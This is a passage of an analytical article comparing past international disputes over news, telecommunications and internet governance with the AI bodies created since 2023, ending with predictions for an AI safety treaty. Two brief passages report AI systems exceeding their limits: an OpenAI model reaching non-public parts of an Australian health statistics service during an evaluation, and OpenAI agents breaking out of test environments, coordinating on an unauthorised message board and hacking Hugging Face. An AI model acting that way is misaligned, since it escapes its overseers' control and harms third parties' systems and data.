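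In this explanation, the real division is between countries that own the networks and countries that pay to use them. Developing countries certainly had economic interests at stake. They were losing income from international calls when the Dubai conference met, and at UNESCO they had earlier wanted transmitters and training.

The statistics support a version of this explanation. Both Bader and Hulvey found that the spread of the internet helped predict who signed. Hulvey also found, to her surprise, that states with higher income per person were more likely to sign after controlling for other factors. The rich Gulf monarchies, for example, signed. So what mattered seems to have been a lack of internet connections rather than a lack of money.

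The poor states' conduct in Dubai suggests that money was not their main concern. The conference dropped the African proposals on invoices and charges, which might have brought in revenue, and most African states signed anyway. They fought hardest for a right of access that came with no funds or means of enforcement. South Africa's closing speech suggests they cared at least as much about having a say.

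Hofmann and Pawlak (2023), in *Governing cyberspace*, offer a reason why such states prefer the UN. Organisations of like-minded countries each develop their own approach to cyberspace and press others to adopt it. Governments in the Global South feel these conflicting pressures most, so they help move the subject to a body where every country has a seat. But members there disagree so much that they can make only piecemeal changes. This explanation fits the cyber security talks well, since universal participation in them brought wide support for the existing norms but very little that was new.

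### Forum rules and forum shopping

The same governments behaved differently under majority voting than under consensus. In 1982 a vote on satellite broadcasting divided states that had agreed on most of the text. In December 2012 a majority at a conference in Dubai passed a clause over Western objections, and the conference split. The following year a UN expert group that included Russians, Chinese and Americans agreed by consensus that international law applies to cyberspace.

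Majority rule makes a split more likely because a challenger with enough votes can get a text to cite and a treaty among its supporters even if the incumbent refuses. Under consensus, the incumbent can block both, so the two sides either find wording they can accept or, as in 2017, fail to agree on a text.

However, the rule can't be the whole cause. The ITU's radio conferences can also take votes, and their members have kept a common set of rules for decades. The Dubai conference had much the same organisation and legal framework but dealt with a different subject. It is also hard to tell whether a vote causes a split or records one that already exists. A delegation has little reason to ask for a vote while it still expects agreement, and Iran asked for the one in Dubai after several attempts at a compromise had failed.

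Forum shopping adds to the problem, because states choose the rule when they choose the forum. Cihon and colleagues distinguish four methods: moving an issue to another body, abandoning a body, creating a new one, and working in several at once so that the bodies compete. The United States abandoned a body when it left UNESCO, and Russia created one with its open group on cyber security. Weaker states also use these methods to challenge existing arrangements.

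The Western choice of forums casts doubt on the common explanation that the splits arose because Western states object on principle to governments running the internet. Flonk and colleagues point out that liberal states accept formal agreements between governments on crime and security, and prefer to make them in Western organisations such as the Council of Europe. The Budapest Convention, for example, is an ordinary treaty among governments. At the UN, Western states were partly resisting a membership that could outvote them.

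### Organised firms and professions

Companies and professional groups helped decide which disputes became public causes. Newspaper publishers campaigned against UNESCO's information order, and technology companies campaigned in much the same way before the Dubai conference. Hulvey recounts that Google warned the conference might put "government handcuffs on the Net". Afterwards, the American trade association CCIA (2012) complained that the internet resolution undermined bottom-up governance and that the vote broke with the ITU's practice of consensus.

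The companies also had access to the negotiators. A member of the American delegation wrote on CircleID (2012) that the delegation's positions drew on some 100 delegates and on outside experts. This might mean that industry wrote the American position, or that the government consulted the people who ran the networks. Either would look the same, because the companies and the government both wanted to keep the existing arrangements.

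Cases where firms disagreed with each other or with their governments are a better test of the lobbying explanation. European telephone companies wanted internet companies to pay for delivering traffic, but no EU government signed the Dubai treaty. Microsoft later proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention", a treaty to restrain cyberwarfare. Flonk and colleagues report that Germany, which normally supports international law strongly, was very reserved about the idea. Large firms with a clear interest did not get their way in either case, so lobbying alone does not explain what Western governments did.

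Firms had more visible success when they and their governments wanted the same agreement. Computer makers pushed for the tariff cuts, and the technical organisations that ran the domain name system made it much easier for the US government to end its contract.

### Countries that do not fit

Singapore left UNESCO in 1985, soon after the United States, but signed the treaty in Dubai. It was rich, and its government tightly controlled the press. If wealth decided the matter, Singapore should have refused to sign in Dubai, while a wish to control content would have given it little reason to leave UNESCO over the information order. Singapore said it left because of the cost of membership, which may be true, and the Dubai treaty cost almost nothing to sign.

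India joined the liberal camp in refusing to sign in Dubai, which fits its being a democracy but not its leading role in the Group of 77. In the later cybercrime negotiations, it sided with China and Iran in asking for a treaty that covered incitement to extremism. A government can evidently oppose a larger role for the ITU and still want international help against dangerous speech. An open internet also suited India's large software industry, which sold its services abroad, though India's delegation never gave this as a reason.

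Kenya refused to sign, citing the wishes of its companies and civil society, while other African countries with similar incomes and the same regional position signed. Kenya's decision is the best evidence from Dubai that organised groups outside the West could influence a government.

Belarus and Armenia are the hardest cases to explain. Both were close to Russia, but neither signed. None of the five explanations predicts this for Belarus, which was authoritarian and far from the American position on most subjects. Belarus may have failed to sign for a bureaucratic reason, and some of the 55 refusals probably had nothing to do with the internet.

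### Which explanation covers which case

Conflict over gains best explains the disputes over domain names and the agreements on radio and trade. In these cases it was fairly clear what each side had, what it wanted and whether it could manage alone. The United States gave way when it needed others' cooperation and otherwise held out. This explanation also fits the failure of 2017, since neither side needed another report.

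Control of content better explains the satellite broadcasting vote and the fight over the scope of the cybercrime treaty. It also explains Western alarm at the 1976 draft on the mass media, but not the American exit from UNESCO eight years later.

No single explanation accounts for the whole result in Dubai. Political regime and the spread of the internet predict most of the signatures. The majority vote explains why the conference ended abruptly and probably why some hesitant states did not sign. The American refusal of a harmless text probably had more to do with later conferences.

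The cases cannot show how much each cause mattered. There are only about a dozen, and they are linked. The same governments took part in most, remembered earlier defeats and reused earlier texts, as when the Dubai resolution quoted half of the Tunis bargain. The causes also overlap, because the rich states were mostly democracies and had most of the companies that profited from existing arrangements. Even the 144 decisions in Dubai concern one text on one night, so they are better evidence of why countries took different sides there than of why some negotiations split and others do not.

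The record also does not show whether the United States acted as it did because it was an incumbent or for other reasons. The United States was the main incumbent, or one of them, in every disputed case, and no authoritarian state ever held a comparable advantage. These disputes therefore do not show whether China would refuse to share control of a network it dominated, as the game predicts, or accept a UN body because of its stated belief in equality among governments.

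## International AI bodies since 2023 and how states have lined up

In the disputes over news, domain names and telecommunications, the United States and its allies already held nearly all of the advantage, but in artificial intelligence they have a rival in China. American companies build the strongest models, but China also has capable ones, and either country could manage without a worldwide agreement. Each has founded a group that the other has not joined. Governments have also created several broader bodies since 2023, but none can give orders to a state or a company.

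| Body | Members | Task and powers | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, since 2023 | Whoever the host invites | Voluntary declarations | The host government |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at the start | Comparing ways to test models | National budgets |
| UN Scientific Panel, 2025 | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Yearly summaries of research, without instructions to governments | UN staff |
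| UN Global Dialogue, 2025 | All UN members, with companies and civil society | Yearly discussion | UN staff |
| Pax Silica, 2025 | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Coordinating supply chains for chips and AI | A proposed American fund of $250 million |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | 29 founding signatories, later 38 | Cooperation and training | Chinese pledges of training places |
| US-China dialogue, 2026 | The two governments | Talks, and warnings about incidents | Not announced |

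### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They included the United States and China, as well as countries from both sides of the Dubai dispute. Eleven of the 28 had signed the 2012 telecommunications treaty and seventeen had not. But the declaration called for little more than studying the risks together. Its most lasting product is a regular scientific report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

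At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese firm Zhipu, promised to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below it. The Chinese government attended but did not join the 27 countries and the EU that signed the ministers' statement.

About sixty countries, including China, India and most of Europe, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI in Paris in February 2025. The United States and Britain declined, for different reasons. The United States objected to the summit's emphasis on regulation, and Vice-President JD Vance said there that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text was unclear about how global governance would work and did not deal properly with national security.

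The United States did not sign the Paris summit statement, but most of its main allies did, including France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, so the split did not follow bloc lines.

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. This time the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration, along with more than eighty other countries and organisations. The text was voluntary and focused on spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the same summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". A government can endorse a voluntary text and still reject global governance, so the declaration's wide support is weak evidence that governments agree about anything difficult.

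### The network of safety institutes

The summits also led to a smaller group with a more technical purpose. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and other governments copied them. In November 2024 the institutes met in San Francisco to form a network. Its first members, which did not include China, were the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, Kenya and the EU.

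The members compare methods, for example by running the same tests on the same model to see whether their results match. They have no authority over each other and mostly depend on companies for access to unreleased models.

The network survived a change of government in Washington, but the word "safety" was dropped from the names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December 2025 the network took a new name built around measurement and evaluation. A government hostile to global governance can still find that work useful, because better tests help its own regulators and companies whatever other states do. The network's membership also resembles the Western side in Dubai more closely than that of any other AI body. Of its nine founding countries, only South Korea and Singapore had signed the treaty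 there.

### The UN panel and the vote against it

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts who summarise existing research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting. Governments had promised both in the Global Digital Compact of 2024.

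Talks over the panel divided rich and poor states, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, had negotiated for the Group of 77, which wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for governments to influence the findings. Nearly everyone agreed on protecting the panel from large technology companies. Governments also wanted to limit the influence of UN agencies, which compete for donations and mandates.

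Secretary-General António Guterres chose forty people for the UN's AI panel from more than 2,600 applicants. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although six months earlier the United States had let the resolution that created it pass without asking for a vote.

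Twelve other governments joined the United States in voting against the principles on satellite broadcasting in 1982, but only one joined it in voting against the list of scientists for a UN body on AI in 2026. The comparison somewhat exaggerates American isolation, since approving a list of scientists commits a government to much less than limiting what its broadcasters may send abroad. Still, governments that had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Dubai treaty voted with China on the AI body.

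The panel has worked quickly. Guterres attended its first meeting on 3 March, and its members met in person for the first time in Madrid in April. The United Nations scheduled the launch of its preliminary report for 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete each round of reports, and its biodiversity panel takes about three.

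Yearly reports suit a technology that changes this fast, but Oweke points out that the slower panels use the extra time for extensive review. He also notes that the resolution left the new panel's working rules vague because governments could not agree on them. Governments help to choose the climate and biodiversity panels' questions and approve their summaries, which lets them weaken the findings but also makes the findings harder for them to disown later. The AI panel avoids this weakening, but governments can more easily disown its findings. The panel is also not fully independent of companies, as four of its forty members have their main jobs at large American technology firms.

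### The Geneva dialogue and the silence on human rights

More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Egriselda López of El Salvador, who also chairs the UN's cyber security mechanism, led it with Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. The United Nations presents the Dialogue as a way for every country, including those with little advanced technology of their own, to influence how the world governs AI. Like the Internet Governance Forum, it is a place for discussion, and it cannot itself create the binding oversight or framework convention that some people have called for. It will meet again in New York in May 2027.

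*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, compares the statements that delegations made. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China does not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither do the statements of Japan, Turkey, or a group of governments that promotes help for countries with little AI capacity. The EU, Australia and Uruguay, by contrast, called for human-centric AI "grounded in international human rights law".

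The scholars conclude that a human rights approach to AI divides governments. They may be right, but the division they found differs from the familiar one. Japan, a democracy allied to the United States, refused to sign in Dubai, while Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77. A joint statement for 134 countries and China can include only what none of them strongly objects to, and a government with a few minutes to speak may leave out a principle it supports. An omission from the joint statement shows that the group could not include a principle or did not care to, but it is poor evidence of what each member believes.

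Developing countries mostly wanted access to AI, along with the skills and institutions to control how people use it. The scholars found that this was the only recurring theme that might produce commitments. Delegations also often called for coordinated or minimal rules, but they proposed little about where governments should deal with threats to peace and security.

The demand for access to computing power and models resembles developing countries' requests for transmitters at UNESCO in the 1970s and for internet cables in Tunis in 2005. Both times, governments approved of the aim but supplied little money. The UN bodies for AI also have little to hand out, which gave China an opening.

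### The Shanghai organisation

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, but for a year no country publicly committed to joining. On 16 July 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement in Shanghai with representatives of 28 other governments. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the body will be an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. It will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, work by "extensive consultation", and promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. The summary lists these aims but gives no indication that the organisation could inspect a laboratory, set a binding standard or settle a dispute. Even supporters of Western policy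 could accept most of the wording, which was also true of the UNESCO texts by 1980.

The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization are mainly developing countries. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. With China, that makes 29 founders, so the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and the European Union's members are not among them, nor is any Latin American country except Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) names Ethiopia and Cameroon among the African members, and Xinhua names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia among the Asian ones.

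China kept recruiting after the ceremony. In November the standing committee of its parliament ratified the agreement, and Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said there were 38 founding members (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*). Guo said that China was taking the lead in ratifying as the initiator and host. President Xi Jinping had announced in July that the organisation had come into being, but it must have had little legal standing then, since even China, its founder, had not yet ratified the treaty.

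Chinese leaders present the organisation as a service to poorer countries. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi described it as an answer to the call of the Global South. Guo said in November that it would concentrate on practical cooperation and building countries' abilities, and that all countries should share in what AI brings.

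At the same conference Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. He also promised cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and the use of a Chinese AI weather-warning system in 30 countries. If China divided the training places equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, each would get seven or eight a year. A finance or health ministry with no AI specialists might value even those few places more than another declaration. China could have made these offers without a new organisation, so how much they strengthen the organisation depends on whether members come to see it as the way to get them.

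China's decision to build an organisation outside the UN is in tension with its official position. In September Guo said that China valued the UN's central role and wanted a fair system of global AI governance, according to Xinhua (2026). The two are consistent if China wants the UN to make any worldwide rules and its own organisation to give practical help. Guterres seemed content with this arrangement. He called the organisation a natural development of an initiative Xi had launched in 2023, and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

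A less generous reading is that China was forum shopping when it created the organisation, as Russia was with its open group on cyber security. As host and main provider of help, China will have more influence in Shanghai than in a General Assembly of 193 members. The organisation's activities so far fit the more generous reading better, but it has hardly begun to operate, and an agency founded to provide training can later write standards.

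### Washington's alternative

The United States rejected the organisation three weeks before the signing ceremony. On 25 June 2026, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau told a meeting in Washington that "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance" in bodies such as the UN and the "so-called" Chinese organisation. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) also quotes his explanation that companies, not governments, had built the frontier technology.

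Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, put the American case more positively. "Governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction," he said, but through that of opportunity. He criticised digital sovereignty, which he took to mean a country trying to build and control every layer of its own technology. He proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, the ability to contribute to the next breakthrough as one of a group of specialised, trusted partners. His argument is aimed at allies as much as at China, since Europeans also talk about depending less on American technology. A country that follows his advice may innovate more, but it will also rely on the United States for much of what it does not make.

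The meeting was a summit of Pax Silica, a group the State Department had started in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF (2026) describes the group's purpose as reducing members' dependence on vulnerable supply chains for minerals, energy, computer chips and AI infrastructure. India joined in February, during its own AI summit, when Helberg said that the signatories were refusing "weaponised dependency" (ANI, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026). By August the group had 25 signatories.

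Pax Silica was founded by a declaration rather than a treaty, and it is not a body for governing AI. The closest American equivalent to a rulebook is a separate AI declaration launched at the June summit, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes as a commitment to favour growth over strict regulation. By August, 35 countries had signed it. China later claimed 38 founding members for its organisation. Each group makes up less than a fifth of the UN's membership.

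In November ten of the partners went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration, in which they promised to protect the goods, software, materials and knowledge in the AI supply chain, and the ports, communications and energy supplies on which it depends. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, listed the signatories as the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. The EU had signed the original declaration but did not sign this one. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) set the agreement in the context of competition with China.

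The State Department plans working groups on AI adoption, supply chains and security. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to check cargo in Panama, but questions how the United States will pay for and supervise them.

Asked about the declaration, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles (Zeng 2026, for the state-run China News Service). China's own group is open to new members. But Pax Silica can offer members something an open group does not, because a promise of reliable chips is worth more if some countries do not get one. In this respect it works more like the trade agreements of the 1990s than like the UN's texts on the internet. Members gain something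 from their partners that they could not easily get alone, which gives them a reason to stay.

### The US-China incident channel

The two rivals also negotiated with each other. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 officials discussed AI again during trade talks, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. A summit in Washington followed a few days later.

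China and the United States announced that they would open a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session planned for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese foreign ministry called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

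Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reports that these questions were still open two months later, in mid-November, and that public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

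An incident from June shows why the threshold matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. It is unclear whether an event like this would call for a warning to Beijing, or how Australia would benefit from a channel it does not belong to. Two governments can move faster than 193, but the accidents their agreement covers may affect countries outside it.

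The two sides also described the agenda differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks on testing advanced systems before release and on keeping humans in charge of important decisions. He also wanted to share testing methods, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The Chinese summary mentioned only risks and benefits. When a journalist asked in October when the first session would be, Mao Ning said to ask the responsible department (Wallstreetcn).

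### What the November meeting produced

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit. Neither government seems to have published an account of a separate session of the new dialogue by early December. A session may have taken place without publicity, or the leaders' own discussion may have replaced it.

Trump said afterwards that both countries thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", in an interview quoted by BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding, but he gave two versions of it. One was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, according to a Reuters report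 carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The first promise would rule out a drone that chooses and attacks a single vehicle on its own, while the second would probably allow it. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Without an agreed text, it is hard to say which version Xi accepted.

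The leaders were further apart on rules for everyone else. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Xi's call for human control over the technology with Trump's warning that regulation could hold back innovation. Trump said he opposed strong regulations to control and suppress AI: "Frankly, I won't allow that." Three days before the meeting, his government had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent saw no contradiction. He thought American laboratories had to stay ahead for security, but that this had "nothing to do with competition" over keeping humans in military decisions. Both countries had similarly accepted common cyber security norms at the UN while developing their own capabilities. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

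### The new line-up and the old one

The table compares the states that signed in Dubai with the ten countries that signed in San Francisco and thirteen of the founders of the Shanghai organisation, to help judge whether states have changed position since Dubai.

| | Signed in Dubai in 2012 | Did not sign | Not among the 144 entitled to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, United States | None |
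| Shanghai organisation, 2026 (named founders) | Brazil, China, Cuba, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Russia, Venezuela | Belarus, Serbia | Cameroon, Ethiopia, Laos, Pakistan |

The core of each side is the same as before, but six states have switched sides. The most striking switch is that of the United Arab Emirates, which sponsored the joint text with Russia and China on government control of internet names in Dubai but in 2026 joined a group whose leading member dismisses global governance as a myth. The Emirates has spent heavily on data centres and needs American chips for them, which probably explains the switch better than a new view of sovereignty would. South Korea's switch is less surprising, since it was already an American ally when it signed in Dubai and is one of the world's largest chip makers.

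Serbia and Belarus moved in the other direction, refusing to sign in Dubai but joining in Shanghai. Belarus's refusal was always hard to explain, so its presence in Shanghai looks like a return to the expected pattern. Serbia is a candidate to join the EU, yet it helped found a body that no EU member joined.

These crossings mean less than a change of vote on the same question would. In Dubai, governments had to choose for or against one treaty on a single day. The AI groups do different things, and joining one does not prevent a country from joining another. Brazil and Indonesia endorsed the Bletchley and Paris texts before signing in Shanghai. India, Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates signed in San Francisco but also belong to the Group of 77, and Singapore is in the network of safety institutes too. Small and middle-sized states seem to be joining several bodies while membership requires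 little of them, which is sensible when nobody knows which bodies will last.

China's following is also much smaller than the majority it was part of in Dubai. The Shanghai organisation has 38 founding members, but at least 57 of the 89 countries that signed in Dubai are not among them. So far, most governments that supported a larger role for an established UN agency have not joined a new organisation based in China, though some may join later. This fits Hulvey's finding that a proposal can lose support because of China's image, but the organisation is only a few months old and may not have reached these governments yet.

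The old pattern has changed most clearly among Western states. In Dubai, the United States and the whole of the EU refused to sign. On AI, European governments have signed the Paris statement and voted for the UN panel over American objections, but they also want American help with chips. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says the EU signed to secure supplies, coordinate with "trusted allies and partners" and create opportunities for European business. The Commission signed on 25 June, the day of Landau's speech against UN governance of AI. Less than two weeks later, in Geneva, the EU asked the UN's new forum to ground AI in human rights law.

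## Proposals for an AI safety treaty and agency: what the earlier cases predict

In September 2026 some governments and company leaders asked for more than the forums and voluntary declarations states had created since 2023. Finland and Norway gathered signatures for a statement on an international AI institution, Singapore raised the idea of a treaty, and the heads of three AI companies took proposals to the UN Security Council. Nobody has published a draft treaty yet, so the earlier disputes can still be used to forecast what would happen to one.

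### The Finnish-Norwegian call and Singapore's convention

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the statement led by Finland and Norway, is less than a page long. It calls on companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It calls on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI models cross certain capability thresholds.

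Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, described the proposal as a call for binding international oversight, but the word "binding" does not appear in its text. Only testing is described as mandatory. Companies would test under their own protocols, and the text does not specify who would compel them to do so.

The first list of signatories has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Six of the countries had signed the Dubai treaty: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan had also helped found China's AI organisation in July, while Australia, Singapore and the Emirates signed the American declaration on supply chains in November. The call therefore attracted states from every camp, but few of the main AI powers. As of 22 September, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan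 and India had not signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should explore all options, including "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention sets out principles and creates a standing body, but leaves firm obligations to later protocols that each member may join or refuse. The best-known example is the UN climate convention of 1992. The United States ratified it within months, but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission targets for rich countries. A leading AI power could likewise join a convention on safeguards, which would commit it to little, and refuse any later protocols.

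Balakrishnan also suggested an institution to set common technical standards and, as Garekar reports, cited the ITU and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as examples. A body like the ITU would be much easier to create than one like the IAEA, because the ITU mostly helps states that already want their networks to work together, while the IAEA sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

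Balakrishnan thought it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies.

### What the Security Council heard

France, which held the presidency of the Security Council in September, called a meeting on AI for the 23rd. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

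Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises the proposals of the four invited speakers:

- **Yoshua Bengio**, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- **Sam Altman** of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are, and secure channels for sharing warnings about vulnerabilities.
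- **Dario Amodei** of Anthropic wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common safety tests and a way for states to verify each other's commitments.
- **Clément Delangue** of Hugging Face suggested making companies share full records of what their AI agents do.

All four wanted better incident reporting, but in this account none asked the Council to create an agency that could stop a company from training or releasing a model.

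The French foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and international talks to be among governments and by consensus. A binding Council decision on AI is therefore very unlikely.

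France had more success outside the UN. On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which commits them to a common framework for evaluating models and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. The companies also promised to keep a means of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. But the companies are to follow safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so the declaration gives no authority to an international body.

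### Four models for an institution

Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023) set out four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The table matches each with its closest equivalent in late 2026.

| Model | Task | Closest equivalent | What the earlier cases suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and benefits | The UN's scientific panel | Easy to create and easy for governments to ignore |
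| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | The institution in the Finnish-Norwegian call | The standards may spread, but the monitoring would meet resistance |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | China's offers of training and cooperation centres | Wide support and little money |
| AI Safety Project | Pool researchers, computing power and access to models | None | No close precedent |

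Bengio, one of Ho's co-authors, now helps lead the body closest to the first model. According to the paper, the more ambitious models have drawbacks: spreading access to AI could also spread dangerous abilities, and a joint research project could draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most needed.

States could create any of these institutions without the others. The earlier cases favour creating them separately, because governments that disagreed about who should run the domain name system still agreed to hold a yearly forum. The Finnish-Norwegian call puts standards and verification in one institution. If states negotiated both as a package, a government that objected to inspectors might also block the standards.

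### Five predictions

The earlier cases support five predictions, although with different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Prediction | Cases behind it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| States that host the leading AI companies will refuse a worldwide body with power over them | Domain names in Tunis; Dubai | The United States or China accepts outside authority over its own laboratories |
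| Bodies that only assess and discuss will survive | The Internet Governance Forum; the UN cyber security talks | The UN's AI panel or dialogue lapses |
| States left out of a body will found rivals | Russia's response to the Budapest Convention | They wait, and later join |
| Narrow technical rules will spread across blocs | Radio frequencies; tariffs on computers | Each bloc adopts its own tests and definitions |
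| Adopting a text by vote will cost it key members | Satellite broadcasting in 1982; Dubai | A contested vote produces a treaty that both AI powers join |

**Refusal by the host states.** The United States has so far behaved as predicted, declining even proposals that asked little of it. It signed neither the Finnish-Norwegian call, which only asks states to explore an institution, nor the Paris Declaration, which leaves companies under national authority. But governments haven't yet had to decide whether to create a body with real power over companies, so nobody knows how firm the refusal is.

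Pressure from industry explains less of this than it did in the disputes over news and telecommunications. Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in Paris, although their government did not. But voluntary promises burden a company less than inspections would, and Google and Meta did not sign, nor did any Chinese company.

China's position is harder to interpret. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity", warned against "digital hegemony" and wanted technology companies to accept public oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Yet China did not sign either text. It may have disliked the sponsors, preferred its own organisation, or been unwilling to open its laboratories to outsiders. The last reason would be the most informative, because no earlier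 dispute showed what an authoritarian state does when it holds the advantage itself.

**Survival of discussion bodies.** The UN's panel and dialogue have survived their first year despite American hostility, but this is an easy test because international bodies seldom close while they have funding. Strengthening them is harder. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the former Kenyan negotiator Tony Oweke says the first chance to review the two bodies' mandates will come in 2027 or 2028, and calls winning American support for a larger UN role "an extremely uphill task".

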